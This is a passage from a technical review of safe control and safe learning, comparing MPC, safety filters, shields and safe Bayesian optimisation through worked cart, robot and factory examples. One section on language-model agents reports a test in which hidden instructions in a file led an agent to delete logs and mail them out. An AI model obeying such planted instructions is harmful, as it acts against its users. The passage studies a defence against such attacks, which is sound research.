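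| Data | Enough to justify the bound | Errors that represent those in use | Enough to justify the bound | Outcome counts for each relevant state and action |
| States and actions | Continuous | Continuous | Mostly continuous | Finite |
| Offline computation | Error set and terminal set | Margins and terminal set | Moderate for a predictive filter, heavy for a grid | The whole model |
| Online computation | One optimisation per step | One optimisation per step, larger with sampled scenarios | From a small quadratic program to a full plan | Table lookup |
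| What it optimises | Task cost over the horizon | Expected task cost over the horizon | Closeness to the proposed action | Nothing: the agent chooses among the allowed actions |
| Guarantee | Every step, for any disturbance within the bound | A stated probability per step, plan or mission | Usually as for robust MPC | Absolute, or a stated probability |
| Effect on learning | Learning improves the model, not a separate policy | As for robust MPC | Fewer violations in training; faster or slower learning | As for a filter |
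| If the bound is false | The system may break its limits, and plans may cease to exist | The true risk exceeds the stated one | A certified action can leave the safe set | A permitted action can be riskier than stated |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. A predictive filter and a robust planner can share the same model, tube and terminal set, in which case they differ only in what they optimise. Planners, filters and shields all have worst-case and probabilistic versions, so the type of guarantee depends on the uncertainty set rather than the architecture. A shield can also cover a continuous system if the designer divides its states into cells. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, which is also why Hsu and colleagues put the limit for grid-based reachability at six continuous variables.

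### A runtime layer still needs a true bound

Putting a filter around the agent does not make a learned model's errors harmless. Suppose the cart is at x = 0.7 and the designer assumed a disturbance of at most 0.1, but the actual disturbance is 0.15. A planner that starts from the measured position allows a planned position of 0.9, and a filter allows a move of 0.2, which leads to the same place. In both cases, the disturbance pushes the cart to 1.05, which is off the track.

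The proofs have the same gap. Hsu and colleagues derive the guarantees of reachability filters, barrier functions and backup-controller filters from a single theorem. The theorem requires a monitor that approves an action only if a fallback controller can still keep the system safe under every disturbance in the assumed set. It does not cover disturbances outside that set. Könighofer and colleagues write in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if the model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it.

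*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) studies machines with known dynamics whose sensors sometimes misclassify what they detect. It uses labelled data to estimate intervals for the sensors' error rates, and its guarantee is explicitly conditional on the true rates lying within those intervals.

### The argument for a simpler safety model

Defenders of filters can accept all this and still argue that a filter's model is easier to get right. Hsu and colleagues point out that the safety condition and the task may use different descriptions of uncertainty. A driving agent may rely on a large learned model of traffic and passenger comfort, while a filter that keeps the car on an empty road needs to model only the car's braking, steering and grip. The probabilistic shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues likewise uses a smaller model that merges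 states whose differences don't affect safety. Engineers have fewer quantities to measure in a small model, and once they have validated it, they can reuse it for every later agent.

This is a good reason to prefer a filter to a planner that uses one large learned model for everything. However, the small model's uncertainty set still has to contain the true behaviour, so the disturbance has to account for whatever the model leaves out. Suppose the cart slips by at most 0.03 on dry floor and 0.07 on wet floor. A model that omits the floor surface needs a bound of 0.07 everywhere, but an engineer who recorded slip only on dry days would choose 0.03. Leaving a variable out of the safety model therefore requires evidence that the bound holds across that variable's range.

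A planner can also use the simpler, validated model to enforce the limits while minimising an objective predicted by the learned model. The benefit comes from separating safety from performance, which is built into a filter but optional in a planner.

### What each architecture does better

A planner is the natural choice when the engineer can write the task as a cost function, because it can then trade performance against safety margin over the whole horizon. Suppose a car is moving at 2 m/s towards an edge 2 metres away and can brake at up to 3 m/s². A filter that intervenes as late as possible waits until 0.67 metres remain, then brakes at full strength. A planner whose cost function penalises hard braking can start braking immediately and stop the car with a third of that force.

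Safety filters suit agents whose task nobody has written as an objective function, such as a human operator or a network trained on camera images. But a filter may intervene late, or repeatedly if the agent keeps proposing the same forbidden action.

Shields can enforce rules about sequences of events, such as a minimum time between valve movements. Such rules are awkward to express as limits on a continuous state. The main constraint on shields is model size. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current shields can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

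Experiments have mostly compared methods within one family, as Wabersich and colleagues did when they tested filters on a pendulum. There appears to be no published test of all three architectures on the same machine with the same uncertainty set. The reasons for choosing each one therefore come more from how it works than from measured differences.

### How filters and shields affect learning

In theory, a filter that blocks no more than necessary need not reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if such a filter never changes, an algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges when the filter corrects its actions.

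A safety filter is hard to build from an estimated model. If the uncertainty set is wider than necessary, the safe set shrinks and the filter blocks harmless actions. If the bounds tighten as data arrive, the filter changes during training.

Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive quickly along a circle inside a square wall. One filter simulated a backup manoeuvre after each proposed action, and it allowed no violations during training in any of five runs per task. The other used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered baselines. Agents trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as the baselines, and the backup filter sped up learning on the circle task. The robot could always stop safely, and the backup filter's guarantee assumed accurate simulation,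 so these results are weak evidence about how filters perform with inexact models.

An agent does worse when its safety filter is added only after training than when it trains with the filter. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond its position limits. The filtered agents trained with the filter active, started only from states that the filter could certify, and lost reward for each correction. The highest possible return was 250.

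| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, moderate penalty for corrections | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, ten times that penalty | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

The filter's main benefit was safety during training. The gain in return over the best unfiltered agent was under 2%, much smaller than the variation between runs. The gain on a real quadrotor was also small, 316.1 against 311.7. The table also shows that an agent can come to depend heavily on its filter. With the moderate penalty for corrections, the return collapsed when the filter was removed, and only a larger penalty prevented this. All the agents broke the limits without the filter, so even those that relied on it less still needed it.

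Each training step took about five times as long with all the changes, but the agent needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200. Training to that level in simulation therefore took about twice as long. On a real machine, where each step takes time and causes wear, fewer steps may matter more.

Filters that are too strict can hinder learning. In *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Elnagdi (2026) reports that fixed MPC filters let teams of robots train without collisions and learn faster, but often make agents too cautious to learn well. He therefore adds a second agent that adjusts the filter's constraint parameters during operation, which reduced the number of steps on which the solver failed. To keep a formal guarantee, every setting that agent can choose would have to be valid.

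Könighofer and colleagues found a similar effect with a simulated delivery drone that wind could push into buildings. With shields that allowed a collision risk of 3% or 5% over 20 steps, the drone learned faster and earned a higher reward than with no shield. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour, and the final reward was lower. In another grid task, from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shielded agents reached a high reward early, while an unshielded agent slipped into lava throughout training.

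Wide intervals can make a shield too strict even when its risk threshold is reasonable. Brorholt and colleagues therefore also define an optimistic shield, which assumes the most favourable transition probabilities in each interval. This shield gives the agent more freedom to explore but does not protect against estimation errors.

In practice, the agent should therefore train with the filter it will use later. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) takes this approach with robot policies and explains that they then learn strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections.

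### A decision procedure

All the methods need a state that the controller can observe, a constraint written in terms of that state, and a model that predicts how actions change it. The first requirement is easy to overlook, but a shield can keep a robot out of states marked "collision" only if its camera recognises the obstacles. Scarbro and Mangal relax the first requirement by tracking every belief about the state that fits the observations so far, but more intervals then have to be correct.

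If these requirements are met, an engineer can proceed as follows:

1. List the variables that the constraint depends on and everything that can change them. Choose the smallest model that includes them all, with bounds that physical limits or representative data can justify.
2. If the states and actions are few enough to enumerate, use a shield. If the rewards are also known, compute the best policy directly, since there is no need for a learned agent.
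3. If the system is continuous and the task fits a cost function, try MPC. Check that the optimisation always finishes within one control interval.
4. If the agent already exists, will change often or has a task that nobody can write as a cost, use a filter. With up to about six state variables, compute the safe set on a grid. With more, use a barrier function if a valid one exists for this type of machine, and otherwise a predictive filter or a backup controller.
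5. If a single violation is unacceptable, use worst-case bounds. Otherwise, set an allowed risk for the whole mission and derive the limits for each step from it.

**A robot with measured disturbance limits.** A hospital robot drives along a corridor towards a closed door. Its state is its distance from the door and its speed. It can accelerate or brake at 1 m/s², and slopes and uneven loads change its acceleration by at most 0.2 m/s². It chooses an action ten times a second. A network trained on camera images controls it, so the procedure leads to a safety filter. With two state variables, a grid of 100 × 100 points is enough, and one state is easy to check by hand.

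Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second and the network proposes full acceleration. Within 0.1 seconds, the robot could travel 0.106 metres and reach 1.12 metres per second. Its braking is guaranteed to be only 0.8 metres per second squared, so it may need another 1.12² / (2 × 0.8) = 0.784 metres to stop. The filter should allow the proposal only if at least 0.89 metres remain. Without the disturbance, 0.71 metres would be enough. If the robot's only task were to dock with as little energy as possible, MPC would be the better choice.

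The guarantee depends on the figure of 0.2. In tests on a real quadrotor, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured model errors of up to 0.1267. Because there were many outliers, they set the bound at the mean plus three standard deviations, or 0.0515. By Cantelli's inequality, up to 10% of errors can exceed such a bound unless more is assumed about their distribution. The filter can still be useful, but its worst-case guarantee does not apply. For the hospital robot, the engineer should derive the bound from the steepest slope and the heaviest load, then check it against measurements.

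**A schedule with logged transitions.** A factory has two machines, and the probability that both are broken at once during an eight-hour shift must stay below 5%. Each machine is either broken or at one of 14 levels of wear, which gives 15² = 225 states. Every 15 minutes, a learned scheduler either runs both machines or services one of them. These three actions give 675 state-action pairs, so the procedure leads to a shield.

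The available data are old logs, so the engineer can't choose which pairs they cover. Earlier schedulers' actions also depended on what had happened before. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes a way to use such logs. Before looking at the data, the engineer fixes a number n of observations for each pair. The program then uses exactly the first n observations of each pair and treats any pair with fewer as completely unknown. Choosing n after seeing the counts could bias the result.

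Around the recorded frequencies, Baheri and Wei place a set of all distributions whose absolute differences from them add up to at most

√((2/n) ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)),

where k is the number of possible outcomes, R is the number of pairs and δ is the permitted probability of error. When both machines run, there are four possible outcomes, depending on which machines break. With n = 2,000 and δ = 5%, the limit is 0.110. Half of this, or 5.5%, can go to an outcome that the logs never contain, such as a simultaneous breakdown. Over the 32 decisions in a shift, this outcome alone could bring the worst-case risk to 84%.

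If the outcomes at each pair are independent, Clopper-Pearson intervals are also valid for the same 2,000 observations. They limit the probability of the unseen outcome to 0.58% per decision, or 17% per shift. Getting the per-shift limit below 5% would take about 7,200 observations of each relevant pair, compared with 2.4 million for the other set of intervals. Whether a useful shield exists can therefore depend on the choice of interval. The engineer can also rule out impossible outcomes in advance. For example, if a machine cannot break while it is being serviced, servicing one machine can never lead to a simultaneous breakdown.

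### Language-model agents that act through software

A language-model agent receives a goal in words and pursues it through tool calls, which are requests to software to do things such as read a file or make a payment. No equations of motion describe this process, and the agent's decisions can depend on the whole transcript so far. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual substitute for a physical state, which combines the task's status, the agent's memory and its past tool calls with facts such as whether the user has logged in or personal data has leaked.

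In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) train a network to estimate from the text history how close the agent will come to failure. They also train a policy that takes over when the network predicts the agent will come too close, because refusing to act can itself be dangerous, as when an agent is driving a car towards an obstacle. The method uses no explicit model at runtime. In simulations, it steered agents away from car collisions and bankruptcy. But it has no uncertainty set, so it lacks the kind of guarantee discussed here.

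*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain from records of the agent's behaviour and intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. In household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of task completion. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but fewer tasks were completed than with prompting. The chain's probabilities depend on both how the agent acts and how its environment responds, so a new language model would require new records. A statistical analysis bounds the error in the chain, but the monitor acts on the estimated probability rather than the worst case within that bound.

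Baheri and Wei's method is closest to the shields described earlier. An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files, and their combinations form the states of a finite model. The actions are types of tool call, and one of them, halting, is always available and assumed to be safe. The program uses the confidence sets to compute the worst-case probability of irreversible harm within a fixed number of calls. The result covers every agent that obeys the shield, so the engineer can replace the language model without repeating the computation.

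The shield was tested in a simulated file system, using logs of 4,000 runs by a careful scripted agent. An agent could cause harm by, for example, deleting files and then sending a message, but the logs contained no harmful sequence. A shield that treated the recorded frequencies as exact therefore certified zero risk, and an adversarial agent caused harm in every repetition. The robust shield treated the unrecorded actions as unknown and prevented all harm while forbidding only 4.2% of state-action pairs.

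The same shield then controlled the scripted agent and six configurations of small language models, with no harm in 1,050 runs. In some runs, a file contained hidden instructions to delete logs and mail them out. The largest model followed these instructions in 31 of 39 attacked runs without the shield and in none with it. It completed its real task as often with the shield as without it.

This is good evidence that the shield works when its list of facts is complete, since Baheri and Wei designed the file system themselves. With real software, an agent might leak a file through a tool that the engineer considered harmless. When Baheri and Wei deliberately left out of the list whether the agent had obtained confirmation, a statistical test detected a problem in 4 of the 7 state-action pairs it could check. But the test covers only recorded situations and cannot prove that a list is complete.

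Their theory also shows how much a small omission can raise the risk bound. If the rest of the transcript can change the outcome probabilities by a total of η, the bound rises by up to η/2 per call. With η = 0.01 and ten calls, this adds up to 5 percentage points, which equals the entire risk limit in the file-system test.

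## What happens when the bounds are wrong from the start

A bound can be wrong when the engineer sets it, even if the environment never changes. The controller then calculates its margins correctly from a wrong number, and its plans look the same as valid ones. How far the machine exceeds its limits depends on the kind of mistake and on the controller, as the cart example shows.

### A disturbance larger than the assumed worst case

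The tube planner for the cart assumes |w| ≤ 0.1. It keeps the planned position within 0.8 and reserves 0.2 for the error, which follows e' = 0.5e + w. Suppose the true disturbance can reach 0.15. Starting from zero, repeated worst-case pushes produce errors of 0.15, 0.225, 0.263, approaching 0.3. The error leaves the tube at the second step, and if the planned position is 0.8, the cart is then at 1.025, past the end of the track. If the controller keeps following the old plan, the cart can get arbitrarily close to 1.1. Replanning at 1.025 doesn't help, because a new plan would have to start within 0.2 of the cart, and planned positions can't exceed 0.8.

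With the one-step filter, the same disturbance takes the cart to 1.05 at most, as shown earlier. From there the filter still permits a push of at least 0.15 towards the middle, which leaves the cart at 1.05 again in the worst case. The cart therefore never exceeds the limit by more than 0.05, however long the bounds stay wrong.

The overshoot depends on how strongly each controller corrects. With K = −0.5, the tube planner's feedback removes half of the error at each step, so an underestimate of 0.05 grows to an overshoot of 0.1. The overshoot would be 0.05 with K = −1, the same as the filter's, and 0.2 with K = −0.25. A barrier-function filter with γ = 0.5 also lets the cart drift to 1.1.

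However, the tube handles a single unexpected push better than the filter does. If the error is zero, a push of 0.15 leaves the error inside the tube. If the filter has just allowed a move to 0.9, the same push breaks the limit immediately.

### A distribution with the wrong spread, mean or shape

The chance-constrained planner assumed independent Gaussian disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.05. For a 5% risk at the right-hand end, it needed a margin of 0.095, so it could plan positions up to 0.905. The table shows the long-run risk at that position when the assumption is false.

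| True disturbance | Risk at each step |
|---|---|
| As assumed | 5% |
| Standard deviation of 0.1 | 21% |
| As assumed, plus a constant push of 0.05 | 53% |
| Standard deviation of 0.05, with a correlation of 0.9 between successive steps | 16% |

Doubling the standard deviation shrinks the margin from 1.645 standard deviations to 0.82. The constant push does more damage, although it raises the root mean square of the disturbance less, to only 0.071. Independent noise of that size would produce a risk of 12%, but a constant push accumulates until the average error is 0.1, which is more than the whole margin.

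Correlated disturbances fall between these cases. If the correlation between successive disturbances is ρ, and falls to ρ² over two steps, ρ³ over three and so on, the variance of the cart's error is larger by a factor of

(1 + 0.5ρ) / (1 − 0.5ρ).

For ρ = 0.9 this factor is 2.6, and the standard deviation of the error rises from 0.058 to 0.094. A histogram of one-step errors would still look as the engineer expected, because each disturbance has the assumed distribution. Correlation also makes a constant bias harder to detect. A hundred consecutive errors with ρ = 0.9 estimate the average about as precisely as five independent ones, so a confidence interval for the bias that assumes independence is more than four times too narrow. The worst-case tube remains valid under correlation because it allows for every sequence of disturbances within its bound.

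Heavy tails may have no visible effect at a moderate risk level. Suppose the disturbance follows a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, 0.05, but more very large values. It then exceeds the 5% margin on 4.9% of steps, so a test at this level would not reveal the problem. For a mission of 1,000 steps, the planner needed a risk of 0.005% per step. The Gaussian margin for one disturbance at that level is 0.195, and a Laplace disturbance exceeds it on 0.2% of steps, forty times the intended rate. If the cart aimed for the edge of its margin at every step, the risk for the mission would be about 87% instead of 5%.

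### Safe Bayesian optimisation with invalid bounds

These calculations assume a particular mistake. To measure how often a common shortcut leads to violations, researchers need a task whose true limits they know, and safe Bayesian optimisation provides one. Bayesian optimisation tunes a few numbers, such as a controller's gains, by running the machine with one setting after another and modelling the resulting scores, usually with a Gaussian process. The safe version tries only settings whose predicted lower bound on the score is above a threshold, which is the same interval test that a filter applies to actions. The best-known safe algorithm is SafeOpt, from 2015.

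The 2024 study by Fiedler and colleagues was the first clear demonstration that invalid bounds can lead to constraint violations, although *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) cites a 2019 report of violations caused by badly chosen Gaussian-process settings. To isolate the cause, Fiedler and colleagues generated artificial score functions with a known RKHS norm of 10, which let them compare valid and invalid bounds on the same functions.

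One experiment tested the band μ ± βσ with β = 2, the usual shortcut. The experiment used 100 functions, with 10,000 noisy data sets for each, and a Gaussian process with the correct kernel was fitted to every data set. On average, the true function lay partly outside the band in 27% of the data sets. The standard deviation of this failure rate between functions was 39 percentage points, so for some functions the band must have failed in more than half of the data sets.

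They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, with a threshold that made part of the range unsafe. On one function, SafeOpt tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of the 10,000 runs when β was 2. With the valid formula for β and the true norm, it did so in none. With the valid formula but a norm bound of 2.5 instead of 10, it did so in 1,338 runs, although it was supposed to keep the probability of failure to at most 1%.

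| | β = 2 | Norm bound 2.5 | Norm bound 10 (true) | Norm bound 20 | Lipschitz-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation, average | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs with a violation, worst function | 28.6% | 13.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs that never started exploring | 1.9% | 3.2% | 30.4% | 68.3% | 0.02% |
| Final performance | 88.8% | 88.8% | 82.5% | 76.7% | 90.9% |

Final performance is the score of the setting that the algorithm ranks best, as a share of the highest possible score, with both scores measured from the safety threshold.

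The figures of 2,862 and 1,338 come from the worst of the 100 functions, and the averages are much lower. With a norm bound of 2.5, the average is even below the guaranteed 1%. But the guarantee applies to each function separately, with only the noise being random, and an engineer has one machine with one score function. A benchmark that reported only the average would have passed an algorithm that fails in one run out of seven on some machines.

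The engineer also can't find a good β by trial and error, because the trials themselves would have to be safe. Fiedler and colleagues accept that a constant β can work well when a few crashes are tolerable, but then the algorithm is merely cautious.

Later experiments show the same pattern on more realistic tasks. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) first ran SafeOpt on an artificial function with a norm of 5. SafeOpt tried unsafe settings when the norm bound was 1, and missed the optimum in the available trials when the bound was 25. They then used SafeOpt to adjust reinforcement-learning policies after changing the simulator, for example by adding wind to a lunar-landing task. A small norm bound led to frequent violations, including lander crashes, while a large one mostly led to slow exploration or an early stop.

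An invalid bound doesn't always cause visible harm. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) tuned one, two and three parameters of a simulated vehicle controller, with 100 runs per experiment, and a version of SafeOpt caused no violations. This result is consistent with Fiedler and colleagues' low averages, since an invalid bound is harmless for most functions. But it is weak evidence of safety for that controller, because a violation rate of 3% would still produce no violations in 100 runs about 5% of the time.

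### Confident predictions where there are no data

A band can also be too narrow because the engineer has assumed the wrong kind of function. One example is the car on hilly terrain that Schoellig and colleagues describe. The true height at position p is 0.01·cos(18p), with a hill about every 0.35 units of distance. The models receive noisy height measurements for all but one stretch of the terrain.

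Linear regression with periodic basis functions that match the hills predicts the missing stretch accurately. A Gaussian process with kernel settings fitted to the data doesn't model the hills as repeating, but its uncertainty band widens across the missing stretch. With the wrong basis functions or kernel settings, the predicted height can be wrong while the uncertainty band stays narrow.

A narrow band can miss the true value because its width does not depend on the measured values. Suppose an engineer records 100 errors on the left half of the cart's track, where a slope pushes the cart by 0.03 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. Fitting a single constant to these errors gives a push of 0.030 ± 0.002 for the whole track. If the right half slopes just as steeply the other way, the push there is −0.03, which is thirty half-widths from the estimate.

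The length scale of a Gaussian process can cause the same error less obviously. In the earlier example, one measurement of 0.04 on the track gave a prediction of 0.023 at a distance of 0.3 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.040. If the engineer sets the length scale to 1.2 metres instead of 0.3, the prediction becomes 0.037 and the standard deviation 0.016. With β = 2, the band then runs from 0.006 to 0.068 instead of from −0.057 to 0.104. A true value of −0.03 lies inside the original band but outside the new one.

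A norm bound that is valid for one kernel may be invalid for another. An error that swings from +0.05 to −0.05 over 0.3 metres has a norm of at least 2.25 with the shorter length scale and at least 8.1 with the longer one. An engineer who changes the kernel therefore has to reconsider the norm bound.

When Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt a length scale four times too long, it tried unsafe settings even with the theoretical formula for β. How often this happened is unclear, because they report violations in 12.57% of all runs but only 9.43% of runs on the worst function, and the overall rate can't exceed the worst function's rate. A length scale five times too short hurt performance more. Using a different type of kernel with the right length scale made almost no difference, so in these tests the length scale mattered more than the type of kernel.

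Fitting the length scale during the search makes the safety test depend on a few early measurements. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, many studies of safe optimisation fix such settings in advance, though it is often unclear how to choose them for a truly unknown function.

### Why a very wide bound is no cure

Making every bound generous to allow for error prevented violations in Fiedler and colleagues' experiments, but with a norm bound of twice the true value, more than two thirds of the runs never started exploring. Even with the exact norm, 30% didn't.

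SafeOpt certifies a new setting only if the lower bound at a setting it already considers safe exceeds the threshold by at least as much as the score could drop between the two. Suppose the score at the starting point is 0.5 above the threshold and the band there is ±0.6. The lower bound is then below the threshold, and the algorithm can't certify any neighbour. Repeating the measurement narrows the band, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of repeats. Doubling β doubles the band's width, so narrowing it to the same width takes about four times as many repeats. The experiments allowed 20 trials per run.

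The equivalent failure in planning is an infeasible problem. The tube planner for the cart, for example, finds no plan for disturbance bounds above 0.3. An engineer who then lowers the bound until the solver succeeds has no new evidence that the disturbance is that small. With the RKHS norm, it is hard even to tell which values are generous. An engineer can compare a disturbance of 0.3 metres with experience, but Fiedler and colleagues point out that nobody has a similar sense of what a norm of 10 or 1,000 means for a real machine.

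### Safety from a Lipschitz constant alone

To address this, Fiedler and colleagues propose the algorithm described earlier, whose safety test requires a noise bound E and a Lipschitz constant L but not the norm. It had the best final performance in the table and almost always started exploring.

The absence of violations is less informative, because the experiments gave the algorithm a valid L, computed from the true function and increased by 10%. When L and E are valid, safety follows from the proof. The tests therefore show that the method performs well with a valid L, but they don't cover what happens when L is wrong. For example, suppose a setting scores 0.5 above the threshold, E is 0.02 and the engineer assumes L = 2. The rule certifies settings up to 0.48/2 = 0.24 away. If the true slope can reach 3, the score at that distance may be 0.24 below the threshold.

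Noise can also cause false alarms. A setting exactly at the threshold is safe, but noise can push its measured score below the threshold and trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest setting E to twice the true noise bound, which keeps the measured scores of certified settings above the threshold too.

Tokmak and colleagues object that L is usually unknown too, and about as hard to estimate as the norm. Their example of a difficult function seems to support this. In the system x' = ax, the state shrinks if a is slightly below 1 and grows exponentially if a is slightly above. If the score is the negative of the distance from zero after 1,000 steps, starting from a distance of 1, the magnitude of its slope is 1,000 at a = 1 and about 20 million at a = 1.01, so no useful L covers both.

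L, the limit on how much the score falls per unit of distance, only has to hold where the score is above the threshold. If it holds there, the score can't reach the threshold any sooner than the rule assumes, however steeply it drops afterwards. If the threshold is a final distance of 1, settings from 0 to 1 are safe and L = 1,000 is enough. The rule is sound, but the search is slow because the rule certifies a step of only about 0.001 from a starting point of a = 0.99.

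An engineer who knows from physics or a good simulator how fast performance can change within the safe range can therefore use this method. Engineers can rarely derive a norm from the same knowledge, so Fiedler and colleagues have the better argument on this point.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm but estimate it. Because the data alone give only a lower limit on the norm, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements and computes their norms. It discards the largest norms, nearly 80 of them, and uses the largest remaining one as its bound. If the true norm is an independent draw from the same distribution as the 1,000 computed norms, then, with 99% confidence, the bound has at least a 90% probability of being high enough.

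The new assumption is that the true function comes from the same distribution as the randomly generated ones. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge this and call the method essentially Bayesian. *PACSBO*, an earlier version by Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), assumed instead that the random functions' norms were on average at least as large as the true function's norm.

In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the newer algorithm underestimated the norm twice, well within its allowance of 10%. However, the test functions were also weighted sums of kernels with random centres, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of function. Experiments on a real pendulum are more relevant, though they cover only one search on one machine. Over 30 iterations, the algorithm tuned two gains of the pendulum's balancing controller, improved the controller and tried no unsafe setting. The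 guarantee is also weaker than with a known norm, because the 90% confidence in the norm estimate has to be multiplied by the 99% confidence of the band, which leaves about 89% for the whole search.

To avoid excessive caution, the algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around the settings it has tried. A function has a large overall norm if it is smooth where the machine is safe but erratic where the machine is unstable. The search only needs the smooth part.

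Wenzel and colleagues extrapolate the norm from increasingly dense grids. Instead of an assumption about random functions, their method assumes that the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, though the engineer need not know by how much. The estimates were very accurate in tests on functions of one variable with known norms, using up to 513 points. Wenzel and colleagues say that their upper estimate was never too low, but for a sine wave with one kernel they report 4.49873, which is below the true norm of 4.49880. The error is negligible, but it confirms that the method gives an estimate and not a guaranteed bound.

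Another test applied the method to an MPC controller for a chemical reactor. The controller is a function of two state variables, and the goal was to replace it with a faster approximation. The approximation was built from 50 points, and its error bound, computed with the estimated norm, held at every point of a 100 × 100 grid. On real hardware, sampling that densely could mean trying unsafe settings.

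*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) builds its bounds differently and proves that, given a set of safe settings to start from, each trial is safe with high probability. As with per-step guarantees, this per-trial guarantee is weaker than one for the whole search.

### Bounds for noise that is not Gaussian

While the remedies above deal with the shape of the unknown function, Teutsch and colleagues deal with the noise, and show how much knowing more about it tightens the bounds. At a single point, with a 0.1% chance of the bound failing, the noise part of the bound is 3.9 times the noise level if the tails are no heavier than Gaussian, and 31.6 times if the engineer knows only the variance. Using the union bound to cover 1,000 grid points raises the first factor to 5.4 and the second to 1,000.

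Another run of the control test described earlier used chi-squared noise, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. With a bound designed for such tails, the controller found a safe action in 71.6% of states after 1,000 measurements, but with the variance-only bound it never found one. A third bound, which ignores extreme measurements, worked at first but failed in every state after about 50 measurements because it became more conservative as data accumulated.

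The engineer must therefore know how fast the tails of the noise fall off and, if the noise is correlated, an upper bound on the correlations. Assuming heavier tails or stronger correlations than the real ones is safe but widens the band. Assuming lighter tails or weaker correlations brings back the errors seen on the cart with Laplace or correlated disturbances.

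## What happens when the error distribution changes after deployment

A bound that is valid when the engineer sets it can become invalid later, for example because the environment changes. Suppose the cart's one-step errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, and calibration data give a 95% interval of ±0.098. If worn wheels later raise the standard deviation to 0.07, the same interval contains only 84% of the errors. Heavier traffic can likewise make the intervals around a car's predictions of other road users too narrow.

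The agent can also change the error distribution through its own behavior. In the earlier example, an interval contained 99% of outcomes on dry floor but only 59% on wet floor, where the cart spent a tenth of its time. If the cart spends half its time on wet floor after retraining, average coverage drops from 95% to 79%, even though the floor and wheels haven't changed. A bound that holds for all states and actions at once, such as a valid Lipschitz bound, remains valid after this shift, but a conformal bound doesn't because it holds only on average.

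### How a smaller margin can invalidate itself

The problem is harder when the environment reacts to the agent. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) uses the example of a car and a pedestrian. A model predicts the pedestrian's path. The engineer drives the car according to a cautious plan, records how far each pedestrian strays from the prediction, and uses split conformal prediction to turn these distances into a radius. The planner then keeps the car at least that radius plus a minimum distance from the predicted path.

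If the radius is smaller than the one used for the cautious plan, the new plan takes the car closer to the pedestrian. The pedestrian then steps further aside and strays further from the prediction than the recorded pedestrians did, so the smaller radius no longer fits the prediction errors.

Most of the safety argument still holds after this change. The car still keeps its distance if the pedestrian stays within the radius. But the ranking step fails, so we can no longer conclude that the new pedestrian's deviation is equally likely to take any place among the recorded ones. That step requires exchangeability, and the recorded deviations come from the old plan while the new pedestrian's deviation comes from the new plan.

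Suppose the engineer has 99 recorded deviations and wants 90% coverage. The radius is the 90th smallest deviation, say 0.5 metres. If the new plan makes every pedestrian stray by another 0.2 metres, the radius covers only those who would have strayed by at most 0.3 metres under the old plan. If 60 of the 99 recorded deviations are that small, coverage falls to about 60%. More data from the old plan would not fix this, because pedestrians deviate differently under the new one. Data from the new plan would give a new radius, which would change the plan again.

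A calibrated margin can make a safe system unsafe. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single state x that must not fall below zero. The model assumes that x changes at rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the control moves x in the opposite direction. In the calibration runs, u is always −0.3 and x starts between 0 and 1, so x actually rises and every run is safe.

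Over two seconds, the 90% bound on the model error is 1.34. A barrier-function filter with this margin and γ = 0.5 applies a u of at least 0.84. According to the model, this pushes x away from the limit, but it drives x below zero in every run. The model error is at least 2.5 from the start, almost twice the margin. An engineer would notice in the calibration data that the model has the wrong sign, so the example shows only that such a failure is possible.

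### Adjusting the interval after each miss

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, doesn't need exchangeable data. It uses the update rule that Shi and Jones applied to violations of a limit, but counts misses of the interval instead:

α_{k+1} = α_k + η(α − e_k).

Here α is the target miss rate, η is the step size, and e_k is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The interval at step k has nominal coverage 1 − α_k.

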